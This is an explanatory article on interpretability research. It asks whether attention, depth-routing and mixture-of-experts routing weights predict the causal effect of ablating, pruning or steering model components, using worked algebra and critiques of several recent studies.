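| Current block to attention | 0.338 | 0.245 | 2.44 |
| Embedding to MLP | 0.228 | 0.245 | 6.38 |
| Embedding to attention | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.13 |
| Previous block to attention | 0.099 | 0.174 | 0.02 |
| Previous block to MLP | 0.085 | 0.174 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks to MLP | 0.083 | 0.335 | −0.19 |

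The older blocks matter only through attention, which fits Kimi Team's hypothesis. The embedding doesn't fit, because nearly all its effect passes through the MLPs, which should work locally under that hypothesis. This doesn't refute Kimi Team's account of their own model. Even the weights differ in Javadov's model, which puts slightly more mass on the embedding before the MLPs than before attention.

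No single family was enough. When Javadov kept only the embedding, only the current block or only the completed blocks, accuracy fell to between 17.5 and 24 per cent, no better than guessing. The wrapped model still reached 55.5 per cent accuracy with the current block alone.

Javadov then repeated the ablations in the first nine layers, the next nine and the last ten. The table shows the combinations with sizeable effects, again in nats, and includes the wrapped model for comparison.

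| Source and destination | First 9 layers | Next 9 | Last 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained: embedding to MLP | 6.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Trained: current block to attention | 2.32 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| Trained: current block to MLP | 1.12 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Trained: older blocks to attention | 0.08 | −0.08 | 1.73 |
| Wrapped: current block to attention | 2.71 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Wrapped: current block to MLP | 7.37 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

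Javadov identifies three pathways in the trained model: from the embedding to the early MLPs, from the current block to early attention and early MLPs, and from older blocks to late attention. Outside these pathways, the largest effect was a 0.49-nat drop for the current block and the middle-layer MLPs, and no other change exceeded about 0.2 nats. Javadov proposes that early MLPs bring in information from the embedding, early attention reads the current state, and late attention occasionally reads from older blocks.

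The control weakens one of the three, because the wrapped model also depends on the current block mainly in its first nine layers, so learned routing cannot explain why the effect occurs there. The older blocks were also almost certain to show no early effect, since the first eight layers have no older blocks. But older blocks are available throughout the next nine layers and had no clear effect there, so their late effect is more informative.

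The ablations establish an intervention effect, the third step on the ladder of claims, but they don't show that the description of each pathway's role is correct. Showing that early attention "reads" the current state would require finding out what information travels along the route, for example by patching in the state from a prompt with a different answer.

### How far mass and effect disagree

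Javadov concludes that routing mass and causal importance differ sharply. The best example is the MLP, where the embedding has less than half the mass of the current block (0.228 against 0.603) but five times the effect. Ablating only the source with the largest mass in each destination would have missed the two largest effects in the table.

The same numbers look better for the weights if one asks only where to look. The four combinations with the most mass are also the four with the most effect, and none of the others had a drop above 0.13 nats. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, can be calculated from the differences $d$ between the two ranks of each combination:

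$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 22}{8 \times 63} \approx 0.74.$$

Within the top four, though, the two orders are reversed. In this model, mass was a good guide to which routes were worth testing, but not to which of them mattered most. This fits fairly well with the view that weights are hypotheses, although eight combinations in one model are very little evidence.

Some of the disagreement arises because the families contain different numbers of sources. Before attention, the older blocks have the largest mass, but their 0.368 is hardly more than the 0.335 they would have with equal weights. Dividing each mass by its equal-weight value puts the current block first (1.38), followed by the older blocks (1.10), the embedding (0.79) and the previous block (0.57). The ablation effects have the same order. However, this ratio measures a family's weight relative to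 its equal-weight value rather than its total weight, and the ablation removed whole families. Still, the mismatch before attention was small, and it depends on which measure is used. Before the MLPs, the current block's ratio is still well above the embedding's.

Averaging may account for part of what remains. The embedding's effect lies entirely in the first nine layers, but its mass is averaged over all 28. Weights of 0.5 in the first nine layers, where they matter, and 0.1 in the other nineteen would average 0.229, almost exactly the measured value. Javadov also measured mass only at the last token of the prompt, and only for prompts that the model solved, whereas the drops come from all 200 prompts. The ablations also applied to earlier tokens, so they could have caused the drops while the model was reading the names and words earlier in the prompt, where Javadov did not measure mass.

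It is also uncertain what masking the embedding removes. In Kimi Team's definition the embedding appears in just one source, but if the sources are running states, as in Javadov's formula, every one of them contains it. The wrapped model suggests that the code really uses running states, because it could hardly have managed with the current block alone unless that source contained the whole residual stream. Consider an embedding $v_0$ with a weight of 0.4 and a running state $v_0 + v_1$ with a weight of 0.6:

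$$0.4\,v_0 + 0.6\,(v_0 + v_1) = v_0 + 0.6\,v_1.$$

Masking the embedding and rescaling gives $v_0 + v_1$. The embedding is still fully present, and only the share of $v_1$ has changed. If the trained model uses running states too, the drop of 6.38 nats shows that its early MLPs are very sensitive to the balance between the embedding and later additions, but not what happens when they lose the embedding.

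*Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) treats such overlap as a design defect. Neighbouring running states become more alike with depth, so the softmax has less to distinguish. In a 28-layer model with a source for every layer, the largest weight fell to about 0.2 in the deep layers. The paper calls this nearly uniform, although equal weights among some 25 sources would be about 0.04. When the researchers instead weighted each layer's change and added the result to the residual stream, rather than replacing the stream, the largest weight stayed around 0.6 and the model predicted text slightly better. These weights should also be easier to interpret, because the sources no longer contain one another.

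The previous block is Javadov's example of a source with appreciable mass and no detectable causal role. Masking it throughout the network lowered the average log-probability by only 0.08 nats and left accuracy practically unchanged. But it changed the model's choice on 9 per cent of the prompts (18 of 200), compared with one prompt in the wrapped model. The previous block therefore did affect individual answers, but the gains and losses seem to have cancelled out.

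### Conclusions from one trained model

Javadov reports no confidence intervals. For an accuracy of 54 per cent on 200 prompts, the sampling error alone is about 7 percentage points either way, and the gap between drops of 1.89 and 2.44 nats may well be noise. The gap between 6.38 and 1.25 is less likely to be noise, but both figures come from a single model trained on an artificial task, and another training run might produce different pathways. Javadov acknowledges that the results may not hold for more natural tasks, and does not claim that this is the only solution the design allows.

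The study's broadest conclusion is that visible routing is "necessary but not sufficient" for interpreting a mechanism. The wrapped model supports the claim that it is not sufficient, since its weights were perfectly visible and revealed only a formula. Nothing in the experiment supports the claim that it is necessary. Elhage and colleagues analysed circuits in transformers with ordinary residual connections, and Aswal and colleagues patched the residual streams of models based on GPT-2, which has no depth weights. Visible weights make it convenient to block one route into one part of a layer, but a researcher can do something similar in an ordinary transformer by subtracting an earlier layer's output from the input to that part.

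Javadov also argues that structured depth routing emerges only when routing has been part of training. But the study compares a model trained from scratch with one that never learned routing, and leaves out existing models that learn routing through further training. Luo and Cai trained such models after adding depth weights. The learned weights collapsed onto the most recent layer, and when the constant that favours the current block could change, training increased it. These models mostly returned to ordinary residual connections. Luo and colleagues later fine-tuned a similar model in which the largest weight fell from 0.7 to 0.3 with depth, so the outcome may depend on the training recipe. Javadov did not run the ablations on a fine-tuned model, and lists this as future work.

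## Does a larger weight mean a larger effect?

Before the MLPs in Javadov's trained model, the embedding had less than half the current block's weight but five times its effect. Weight and effect can differ in any network that adds up weighted vectors, and simple algebra shows when to expect this.

### What removing a source does to the sum

Let $F$ be a group of sources, such as three of the words in a prompt, and let $M$ be their total weight. If all the weights sum to one, the weighted sum is

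$$o = \sum_s \alpha_s v_s = M\,\bar v_F + (1-M)\,\bar v_R,$$

where $\bar v_F$ is the weighted average of the vectors in the group and $\bar v_R$ is the weighted average of the rest. Zeroing the group deletes the first term. Masking it and renormalising leaves $\bar v_R$ as the whole output. The two ablations therefore change the output by

$$\Delta o_{\text{zero}} = -M\,\bar v_F \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta o_{\text{renorm}} = \bar v_R - o = M\,(\bar v_R - \bar v_F).$$

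The second formula extends the point of the court-case example from a single sentence to groups. Weight is a factor in both formulas, so a group with almost no weight has little effect unless its vectors are very large. But the other factor can vary just as much. When Pruthi and colleagues trained a network, the vectors of forbidden words grew longer, which made up for their tiny weights.

Engineers use the same algebra to save memory. While a transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache. Deleting some of them frees memory, and the softmax then distributes all the weight over the remaining tokens, which is equivalent to mask-and-renormalise. Deleting one token with weight $\alpha$ and value $v$ changes the attention output $o$ by $\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}(o - v)$. *DropKV* (2026) and *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) both use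 this formula when choosing which tokens to delete.

In *MomentKV*, Li, Li and Lan (2026) measured how large these changes are in LLaMA-3-8B. They kept 128 of 4,096 tokens, using a standard method that favours tokens with a lot of attention. On average the deleted tokens had received less than 8 per cent of the attention, but deleting them changed the output of the attention calculation by more than 20 per cent. One reason is that the average vectors of the kept and deleted tokens were nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular vectors of equal length would give a change of only about 12 per cent, so the average vector of the deleted tokens was presumably also longer than that of the kept tokens.

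A change in the sum still has to affect the model's answer. If the change $\Delta o$ is small, the change in loss is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx g \cdot \Delta o,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $o$. The gradient summarises how the later layers respond to each direction in which the sum can move. A large change perpendicular to $g$ has almost no effect on the loss, and a small change along a direction in which $g$ is large can matter a great deal. For zeroing a single source, the formula gives $-\alpha\, g \cdot v$, which is the product of weight and gradient that did so well in Serrano and Smith's experiments, apart from its sign.

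### An example with three sources

A source's weight may not match its effect, for three reasons. A source with a large weight may have a short vector, or one that later layers hardly use. Several sources may contain nearly the same information, so if one is removed, the others can replace it. And a source with a small weight may point in a direction to which later layers are very sensitive.

If later layers use only the second coordinate of the weighted sum of three sources, A, B and C, the value they use is $0.6 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 5 = 0.56$.

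| Source | Weight | Vector | Change when zeroed | Change when masked, with the rest renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | (2, 0) | 0 | +0.84 |
| B | 0.3 | (2, 0.2) | −0.06 | +0.15 |
| C | 0.1 | (0, 5) | −0.50 | −0.49 |

Zeroing the source with the largest weight has no effect, while zeroing the one with the smallest weight accounts for nearly all of the effect. A heatmap of the weights would rank the three sources in the reverse order of their effects.

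With renormalising, removing A has the largest effect, although the later layers use nothing in its vector. The whole effect comes from B and C, whose weights rise by a factor of 2.5 once A is gone. A arguably has a function here, since it takes up weight and keeps the other contributions small. But someone who saw only the change of 0.84 might well wrongly conclude that A carried important information.

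If later layers read the first coordinate instead, the same numbers show how duplication can make a group of sources look unimportant when they are tested one at a time. The sum is 1.8, of which A supplies 1.2. Masking A and renormalising lowers the sum only to 1.5, because B has the same first coordinate as A. Masking B lowers it to 1.71. Masking both leaves only C and lowers the sum to zero, a drop of 1.8, whereas the two separate drops add up to about 0.39.

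Duplication of this kind matters in real models. In *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) study pruning, the permanent deletion of experts. They score pairs of experts as well as single ones, multiplying the two experts' weighted output lengths on tokens that both process. In GLM-4.5-Air, the average pair score was 33 per cent of the average single-expert score. Because these scores use only lengths, they show that experts often make sizeable contributions together, but not whether those contributions duplicate or cancel each other.

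The formula for renormalising also assumes that the weights originally sum to one. In OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the weights of the active experts sum to less than one. If they total 0.4 and a researcher removes an expert with a weight of 0.1, rescaling the rest to sum to one makes each 3.3 times as large. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026) show how much damage this can do in *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*. They disabled the half of the experts in every layer with the lowest activation and measured perplexity, which is $e$ to the power of the average loss per token.

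| Model | Weights sum to one in training | Intact | Disabled experts zeroed | Zeroed, then the rest rescaled to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | No | 9.00 | 17.21 | 258,621.64 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | No | 10.89 | 798.58 | 16,072.70 |
| Qwen3-30B | Yes | 8.01 | 11.23 | 11.54 |
| Granite-3.1-3B | Yes | 7.89 | 112.63 | 73.98 |

Zeroing the experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite raised the loss by about 0.65 nats per token. Removing the same experts and rescaling the remaining weights raised it by about 10.3, mostly because the surviving experts' outputs suddenly grew. In the two models that already normalise their weights, rescaling made little difference or helped.

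### Multiplying the weight by the length of the vector

Kang and colleagues, like Cunningham and Cirone, improved on raw attention by multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) had already studied a measure of this kind in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. Their measure, value-weighted attention, is the length of the vector that token $j$ adds to a head's output, $\lVert A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j \rVert$.

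They tested value-weighted attention on BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gives a lot of attention to the separator, a marker at the end of each paragraph, even though changing the amount hardly affected its predictions. The separator's vectors are short, and the more weight a head puts on them, the shorter they tend to be (a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary words). The two factors largely cancel out, which explains why changing the weight had so little effect. The separator thus seems to work rather like source A, as a place for a head's weight to go when the head contributes little.

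BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than rare ones. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06. So a heatmap of the weights barely shows that BERT reduces the influence of common words.

Kobayashi and colleagues also trained transformers to translate German into English and used them to align words in the two languages. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 per cent when they chose the source word with the largest weight and 25.0 per cent when they chose the one with the largest weighted vector. The word-alignment program fast_align had an error rate of 28.4 per cent. But a better alignment does not necessarily show what the network relied on, as with the English and French alignments of 2014. The ablations by Kang and colleagues are more direct evidence for the weighted-vector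 method.

Value-weighted attention only partly solves the problem, because a vector's length doesn't show its direction. In the example above, the weighted vectors have lengths of 1.20 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.50 for C. C is much closer to the others by length than by weight, but the ranking is still wrong if later layers read the second coordinate.

*RAZOR* (Song and Zheng, 2026) proves that weights and lengths cannot in general identify the source whose removal would do the least harm. For example, suppose three experts with equal weights output 8, 3 and 10, which average 7. Removing the 8 moves the average by only 0.5, less than removing either of the others. If the 10 becomes −10, every weight and length (here, absolute value) stays the same, but removing the 8 now moves the average by 3.83, and removing the 3 does the least harm (1.33). Any rule that uses only weights and lengths gives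 the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

The remedy is to use the formula for one removed source and measure how far the expert's output is from the weighted average. Song and Zheng add a correction because the router replaces the removed expert with the next one on its list, which may contribute much the same. These calculations are exact for one layer and one removed expert, but they do not account for what later layers use.

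### An audit of expert weights

In June 2026, Engmann and colleagues published a direct test of whether the usual statistics about experts predict the effect of removing them. They used three MoE models, OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and four statistics that engineers use to choose experts for pruning:

- the share of tokens that the router sends to the expert (utilisation rate)
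- the size of the expert's output (activation norm)
- the expert's average routing weight on tokens that it processes
- the standard deviation of its activations

Each statistic is a single number per expert, computed over a whole body of text. Engmann and colleagues tested each statistic in five layers per model, which makes 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model, or cells. In each cell they picked 200 token positions. At each position they ranked the active experts by the statistic, zeroed the highest-ranked one and recorded the change in loss, then did the same for the lowest-ranked one. If the statistic predicts importance, zeroing the highest-ranked expert should usually raise the loss more.

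They express the result as Cohen's $d$, the average difference between the two changes in loss divided by the standard deviation of those differences. A $d$ of zero means no difference on average. If the differences followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.23 would mean that the higher-ranked expert mattered more at about 59 per cent of the positions. To pass, a cell needed a $p$-value below 0.0025 in a $t$-test, a threshold made strict to allow for the 20 tests per model. The result also had to hold in a Wilcoxon test, which a few extreme tokens cannot dominate.

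No cell passed, and no $d$ reached 0.23. Engmann and colleagues then repeated the experiment using the expert's routing weight on the current token instead of a statistic for the whole text. This control passed in one of its 15 cells, the last layer of OLMoE, with a $d$ of 0.231. They conclude that the method can detect an effect, and that statistics over a whole text do not justify predictions about removing an expert at one token.

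The conclusion is reasonable as a warning, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, partly because removing an expert did very little in most of the layers where Engmann and colleagues measured this separately. In OLMoE, each token passes through eight experts per layer. Removing the seven with the largest weights raised the loss by at most 0.083 nats on average in the five layers they tested between the first and the tenth. Removing only the top expert raised it by 0.009 to 0.029 nats. Where it makes little difference which expert is removed, no statistic can predict well which one matters most. In the last layer, where removing seven experts raised the loss by 0.431 nats, the current weight had some success as a predictor.

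The control is also weaker evidence about the other layers than Engmann and colleagues suggest. One success in 15 shows that the test can detect an effect of that size in the last layer of OLMoE, but not that it would have found the smaller effects one would expect elsewhere, since with 200 positions a cell needs a $d$ of about 0.22 to pass the stricter threshold.

Even the one successful control is doubtful by the audit's own rule, because its Wilcoxon test gave a $p$-value of 0.019, above the control's threshold of 0.01. Engmann and colleagues dismissed a result of almost the same size as noise because its Wilcoxon $p$-value was 0.036. That result was for the standard deviation of activations in the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, which had a $d$ of 0.222 and passed the $t$-test. It is hard to see why one result should count as a signal and the other as noise.

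Their detailed results also show a pattern that doesn't appear when each cell is tested separately. For each ranking, the table gives the number of cells with a positive $d$ and the average $d$ over all 15 cells.

| What ranked the experts | Cells with positive $d$ (of 15) | Average $d$ | Largest $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation rate | 10 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Activation norm | 14 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
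| Average weight when active | 8 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Standard deviation of activations | 12 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Weight on the current token | 13 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Engmann and colleagues describe the signs as inconsistent, as one would expect if there were no effect. That is true for the average weight, but the sign for the activation norm was positive in 14 of 15 cells. If the cells were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 2,000 attempts. They may not be independent, since they all use the same texts, but a weak positive effect seems more likely than none. The current weight does slightly better, but an average $d$ of 0.08 is too small to justify choosing between two active experts at one token.

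Averages may be a poor guide, because OLMoE's last layer matters a great deal to a few tokens and hardly at all to most. When seven of its experts were missing, the median increase in loss was below 0.02 nats, but for one token in 20 the increase was more than 2.6 nats, which divides the probability of the right word by more than 13. The audit compares experts at the same token, so it does not test whether routing weights could identify the tokens where the increase is large.

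An analysis in the audit's appendix suggests that an expert's weight is a fair guide to how much its removal changes the layer's output, but that the size of this change is a much weaker guide to the effect on the model's final scores. Across the 60 experts in a layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, an expert's weight had a rank correlation of 0.56 to 0.74 with the distance by which its removal moved the layer's output. Part of that correlation is built in, because the distance is the weight multiplied by the length of the expert's output. The distance had a correlation of only 0.08 to 0.39 with a measure of how far the change carried through to the final scores.

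### Averages over a corpus and weights at one token

The audit compares two different kinds of number, which can disagree. Suppose that in a text of 100 tokens, expert X processes two tokens with a weight of 0.6 each, and expert Y processes 50 tokens with a weight of 0.1 each. Y has the larger total weight over the text, 5.0 against 1.2, but X has six times Y's weight at any token they both process.

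Which number is more useful depends on the question. An engineer who has to delete one of the two experts permanently cares about the total damage over all tokens, and Y's frequent use is a good reason to keep it. Someone who wants to explain the model's answer at one token should start with X. The utilisation rate is unlikely to help with this second task. The main reason to expect frequent use to matter is that deleting an expert can do no direct harm at tokens it never processes, and that reason doesn't apply here because the audit compares only experts that are active at the chosen token.

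Engmann and colleagues accept that their audit does not show that pruning by such statistics fails. They say it works because many experts are redundant, so it hardly matters which ones an engineer deletes. Studies of pruning do not fit this explanation well. Song and Zheng deleted half the experts in every layer of two newer models and averaged the scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics, programming and several other skills.

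| How they chose which experts to keep | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Kept all experts | 44.8 | 61.6 |
| Most often used | 27.9 | 50.0 |
| Longest output | 35.0 | 52.4 |
| Largest weight times length | 34.5 | 55.7 |
| Largest effect when removed, with the rest renormalised | 37.5 | 57.6 |
| The same, allowing for the replacement expert | 40.1 | 58.7 |

The choice matters, since the best and worst methods are 12 points apart on one model and nearly 9 on the other. With one exception, the scores also rise as the method includes more of the factors that should matter according to the algebra. The last two methods also average over tokens slightly differently, which could account for part of their lead. When only a quarter of the experts were removed, the gap shrank to about 4 points, so the explanation that most choices are harmless may be right for light pruning.

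Tseng and colleagues found much the same in three other models. Frequency of use was the worst of five methods in 43 of their 54 comparisons. By contrast, *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) reports that frequency and average routing weight are effective guides to importance, although its methods combine them with other information. In *UMoE* (2026), which prunes experts before further training on one subject, frequency was competitive with weight times length, while length alone did worse. Further training may reduce the difference between a good and a mediocre choice of which experts to prune.

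Frequency may still be better than chance, even if it was the worst of five sensible methods. When Cheng and colleagues disabled a quarter of OLMoE's experts and rescaled the rest, perplexity was 7,086 if they disabled the least used experts and between 10,203 and 12,873 if they chose at random. Frequency therefore helped, although the rescaling had already ruined the model.

*REAP the Experts* (2025) uses a measure between the two kinds of number. It multiplies the weight by the length of the output and averages the result over only the tokens that an expert processes. According to the paper, averaging over all tokens could lead an engineer to delete specialists that the model seldom uses but that matter a lot when it does. In the example, this method would score X higher than Y if their outputs were equally long. But it gives each expert only one score, which doesn't show which of the tokens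 X processes depend on X most.

### Separating changed weights from changed content

All the experiments so far removed something. In ordinary use, weights and vectors change together from one prompt to the next, and a researcher who sees a token go to different experts may want to know how much of the change in the output is due to the new route. In August 2026, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim found a way to separate the effect of the route from that of the vectors in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*.

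They ran the same model on the same question twice, once by itself and once after a worked example. Some training methods use such a pair of runs, teaching the model to answer without the example as it would with it. Let $g_j$ be the weight of expert $j$ and $h$ the token's vector in the run without the example, and let $g'_j$ and $h'$ be their counterparts in the run with it. Then the change in the combined output of the experts is

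$$\sum_j g'_j f_j(h') - \sum_j g_j f_j(h) = \underbrace{\sum_j (g'_j - g_j)\, f_j(h)}_{\text{gate term}} + \underbrace{\sum_j g'_j\,\bigl(f_j(h') - f_j(h)\bigr)}_{\text{content term}}.$$

The gate term is how much the output would have changed if only the weights had changed. The content term is the additional change from giving the experts a different vector. Suppose two experts' weights change from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5 each, and their outputs change from 4 and 2 to 5 and 3. The total rises from 3.4 to 4.0. The gate term is $-0.2 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 2 = -0.4$ and the content term is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.0$. The weights changed considerably, but that change alone would have lowered the total, which rose because both experts' outputs increased.

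Caruzzo and colleagues measured the gate and content terms in seven models on medical questions and mathematics problems. The gate term was 8.5 to 13.9 per cent as long as the layer's output, but only 1.9 to 6.1 per cent as long as the residual stream, which the next layer takes as input. They call this second percentage exposure. On the medical questions, Qwen3-30B and OLMoE had similar gate terms relative to the layer's output (13.3 and 12.4 per cent), but OLMoE's exposure was much higher (5.6 per cent, compared with 1.9) because its experts contribute a larger share of the stream. In every model, the content term was 1.6 to 4.1 times as large as the gate term.

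The gate term is also small when experts duplicate each other. Moving a weight of 0.2 from one expert to another changes the output by 0.2 times the difference between their outputs, which is zero if those outputs are the same. Caruzzo and colleagues tested an existing model assembled from four versions of one ordinary network. Its weights moved about as much as usual, but the gate term was only about 1 per cent of the layer's output. They suspect that the four experts are too similar for the choice between them to matter.

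One experiment tested whether the gate term affects what a model writes by adding it to the run without the example, in every MoE layer of three of the seven models. This changed the model's first choice of next token in 3.1 to 4.0 per cent of cases. Giving the model the example changed it a little more than twice as often. Replacing the gate term with random vectors of the same length produced 58 to 74 per cent as many changes as the gate term did. Most of the gate term's effect therefore seems to come from the size of the disturbance rather than its direction.

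In a further comparison with random vectors of the same length, the content term had between 5.6 and 80 times their effect, while the gate term had about 1.5 to 2 times. The content result illustrates sensitive directions, because the later layers respond far more strongly to the changes in content that an example produces than to arbitrary changes of the same size.

The changed weights altered some answers, and more often than noise did, so the results do not show that routes are irrelevant. The effect did not follow exposure either, so a small exposure does not guarantee a small effect. The split into two terms is also not unique. Multiplying the change in weights by the experts' *new* outputs gives a gate term of nearly the same length but a noticeably different direction, and Caruzzo and colleagues tested the effect of only one version. Their results do rule out judging the influence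 of a new route by how much the weights have moved.

### A test that could settle the question

A decisive test would need layers where it matters which expert is removed. In many layers it doesn't matter, either because the experts duplicate each other or because other parts of the model make up for the loss. For instance, when Athmaram and colleagues removed a single expert that a model had selected for a particular subject, the drop was not reliably larger than when they removed a matched expert.

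In some layers, removing a single expert can have a large effect. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that, for the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing one expert in one layer lowered the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6 to 3.9 per cent. These removals targeted the expert with the largest weight, so they don't show whether removing a lightly weighted expert would have had less effect.

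The last layer of OLMoE would be a good place to start. A researcher could remove each of the eight active experts in turn at the same token, instead of only the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. Comparing experts within one token and one layer holds everything else constant, including how hard the next word is to predict. The researcher could then compare the measured effects with the current weight, weight times length, distance from the combined output, weight times gradient, and the averages over a whole text. Tokens on which the eight weights are nearly equal should count for little, since the experts' ranking there is almost arbitrary. In the audit, the gap between the effects of the highest- and lowest-ranked experts in this layer tended to be wider where their weights differed more, though the rank correlation was only 0.20.

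Comparing these measures would be more informative than any one measure's score. If the current weight did as well as the measures that include the vector, charts of expert weights would be a fair guide to importance in that layer. If weight times gradient did much better, the weights would mainly be failing to reflect which parts of an expert's output later layers use. If every measure failed where removing an expert clearly mattered, the cause would have to be how later layers respond to large changes, which a gradient cannot capture.

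## Does sending a token by another route change the output?

Removing an expert shows what a layer loses without it, but not whether the router's choice of that expert mattered. Suppose two experts each have a weight of 0.5 and output 4, so the layer outputs 4. Zeroing one halves the layer's output. Replacing it with a third expert that also outputs 4 changes nothing, so the router could have picked the third instead. Researchers test the choice itself by keeping the token's vector and the number of active experts the same and changing only which experts run.

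### Why the vector has to stay the same

The router computes its scores from the token's vector, and the experts then process the same vector, so the vector affects both the route and the output. If tokens in religious texts tend to reach certain experts, and the model tends to continue those texts with religious words, the vector could explain both patterns even if the experts add nothing religious.

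Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that the apparent specialisation of experts reflects the geometry of these vectors. Because the router multiplies each vector by a matrix, the scores of two tokens differ by

$$r - r' = W^g\,(h - h').$$

Tokens with similar vectors must therefore get similar scores, and usually the same experts. Wang and colleagues confirmed this in five models. Their measurements also show that very different vectors can get similar scores, as one would expect if the router ignores part of each vector. This conflicts with their claim that similar routing requires similar vectors.

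They then looked for cases where the routing is hard to describe simply. They took solutions by 60 different models to 30 competition math problems and ran them through three MoE models. When two models had solved the same problem, their solutions shared only about 60 per cent of their most used experts, roughly the same as when one model had solved two different problems. In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon went to the same experts when the model processed them as input.

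These findings are a good reason to distrust names such as "the mathematics expert". But a route that the vector fully determines can still affect the output, and one of Wang and colleagues' own experiments suggests that it does. When they kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b, the loss on prompts rose by less than 10 per cent, but the loss on the answers that followed rose substantially.

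### Steering tokens onto a chosen path

*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* proposes that a token's path, the sequence of top-scoring experts it visits from layer to layer, has a clearer meaning than any single expert. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon takes visibly different paths when it comes before a type in Python code, introduces a list or separates hours from minutes. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens that shared a path through nine middle layers often had related meanings, even across English, Chinese and Spanish. These findings all come from observing routes. Athmaram and colleagues tested whether the paths affect the output by forcing tokens onto them.

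To build a path for religion, with one expert per layer, the researchers ran tokens such as "prayer" and "scripture" through Qwen3-30B-A3B. In each layer, the expert that most often had the highest router score became the target. While the model generated text, they added a constant, usually 8, to the target's router score in layers 16 to 31. The target then joined the active experts, and the router chose the other seven as usual. As a control, they added the same constant to the scores of a path of randomly chosen experts.

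Steering the colon gave the clearest result. After a colon that should introduce a Python type, the unsteered model wrote types such as "List[int]", and digits made up 8.7% of its output. When the researchers steered the colon and the tokens after it onto the clock-time path, this time in layers 8 to 39, the share of digits rose to 79.2%. The random path lowered it to 1.8%. Athmaram and colleagues report a 44-fold increase over the random path, but the increase over the unsteered model is about ninefold.

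A ninefold increase is still large, and it shows that changing the route can change the text. It is less clear that the path carries the meaning "clock time". One steered continuation was "188108824081", which is not a time. The path may just favour digits, which are common after the colon in a time.

For religion, the researchers built the path from Chinese tokens and measured English words, so that repeating the tokens used to build the path would not raise the score. They steered 60 neutral prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". English religion words were 7.1 times as probable as on the random path, and words on a second list, not used to build the path, were 12.4 times as probable. The effect was also larger than on any of 30 other random paths.

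Yet steering towards a concept hardly changed what the model wrote. Money words, for example, became 3.6 times as probable as on the random path but appeared no more often in the generated text. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that formats persist because they reinforce themselves, as when one digit makes another more likely, and that topics don't reinforce themselves. They have some evidence for the claim about formats. When they steered only the first four of twelve generated tokens, digits made up 0.60 of the output, so the model must have kept writing digits after the steering stopped.

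They did not test the second half. A simpler explanation is that the two paths may differ in their effect on the text mainly because the clock-time path raises the probability of its own tokens much more than the religion path does. On the religion path, all the listed religion words together had a probability of only 0.83 per cent, up from 0.12 per cent on the random path, so a model that picks likely words would seldom write one. With the same bonus in the same layers, the clock-time path gave its own tokens a probability of 46 per cent.

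The names of the paths also did not reliably predict their effects. Of nine concepts, religion and money responded strongly and law weakly. Medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time did not respond reliably. Promoting the nature path made religion words more likely and nature words less likely. The experts that most often handle nature words evidently do not, in general, make the model produce them. One possible reason is that a single expert may apply different transformations to inputs from unrelated subjects, as Lasy and colleagues suggest. If so, sending a neutral prompt to an expert that often handles nature words may not trigger the transformation it applies to those words.

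### The weight that a forced expert receives

Athmaram and colleagues changed more than the choice of experts. Adding 8 to a score multiplies its exponential by $e^8$, or about 2,981. An expert that would otherwise have had a weight of 0.01 therefore gets

$$\frac{2981 \times 0.01}{2981 \times 0.01 + 0.99} \approx 0.97.$$

In the experiments, steering raised the target expert's weight to about 0.96, while an expert that comes first naturally has about 0.42. The other seven experts shared the remaining 0.04, so steering also removed most of their contribution. The extra weight affected the output even when the target experts already came first. With a bonus of 6, the clock-time experts came first in every steered layer, but raising the bonus to 8 still increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.139 to 0.457.

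The researchers forced either the religion expert or a random expert into the active set at several fixed weights, to separate the effect of the expert from the effect of its weight. At a weight of 0.42, the religion expert made religion words 3.45 times as likely as in the unsteered model, while random experts never raised them above the unsteered level. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared (0.95 times).

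The first result is encouraging, but it does not quite show an effect at a natural weight. The researchers set the weights before the model rescaled them to sum to one, so the religion expert received 0.55 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. The natural weight, 0.42, lies between the one that had an effect and the one that didn't. Even at the higher weight, the increase was statistically uncertain on the second list of religion words.

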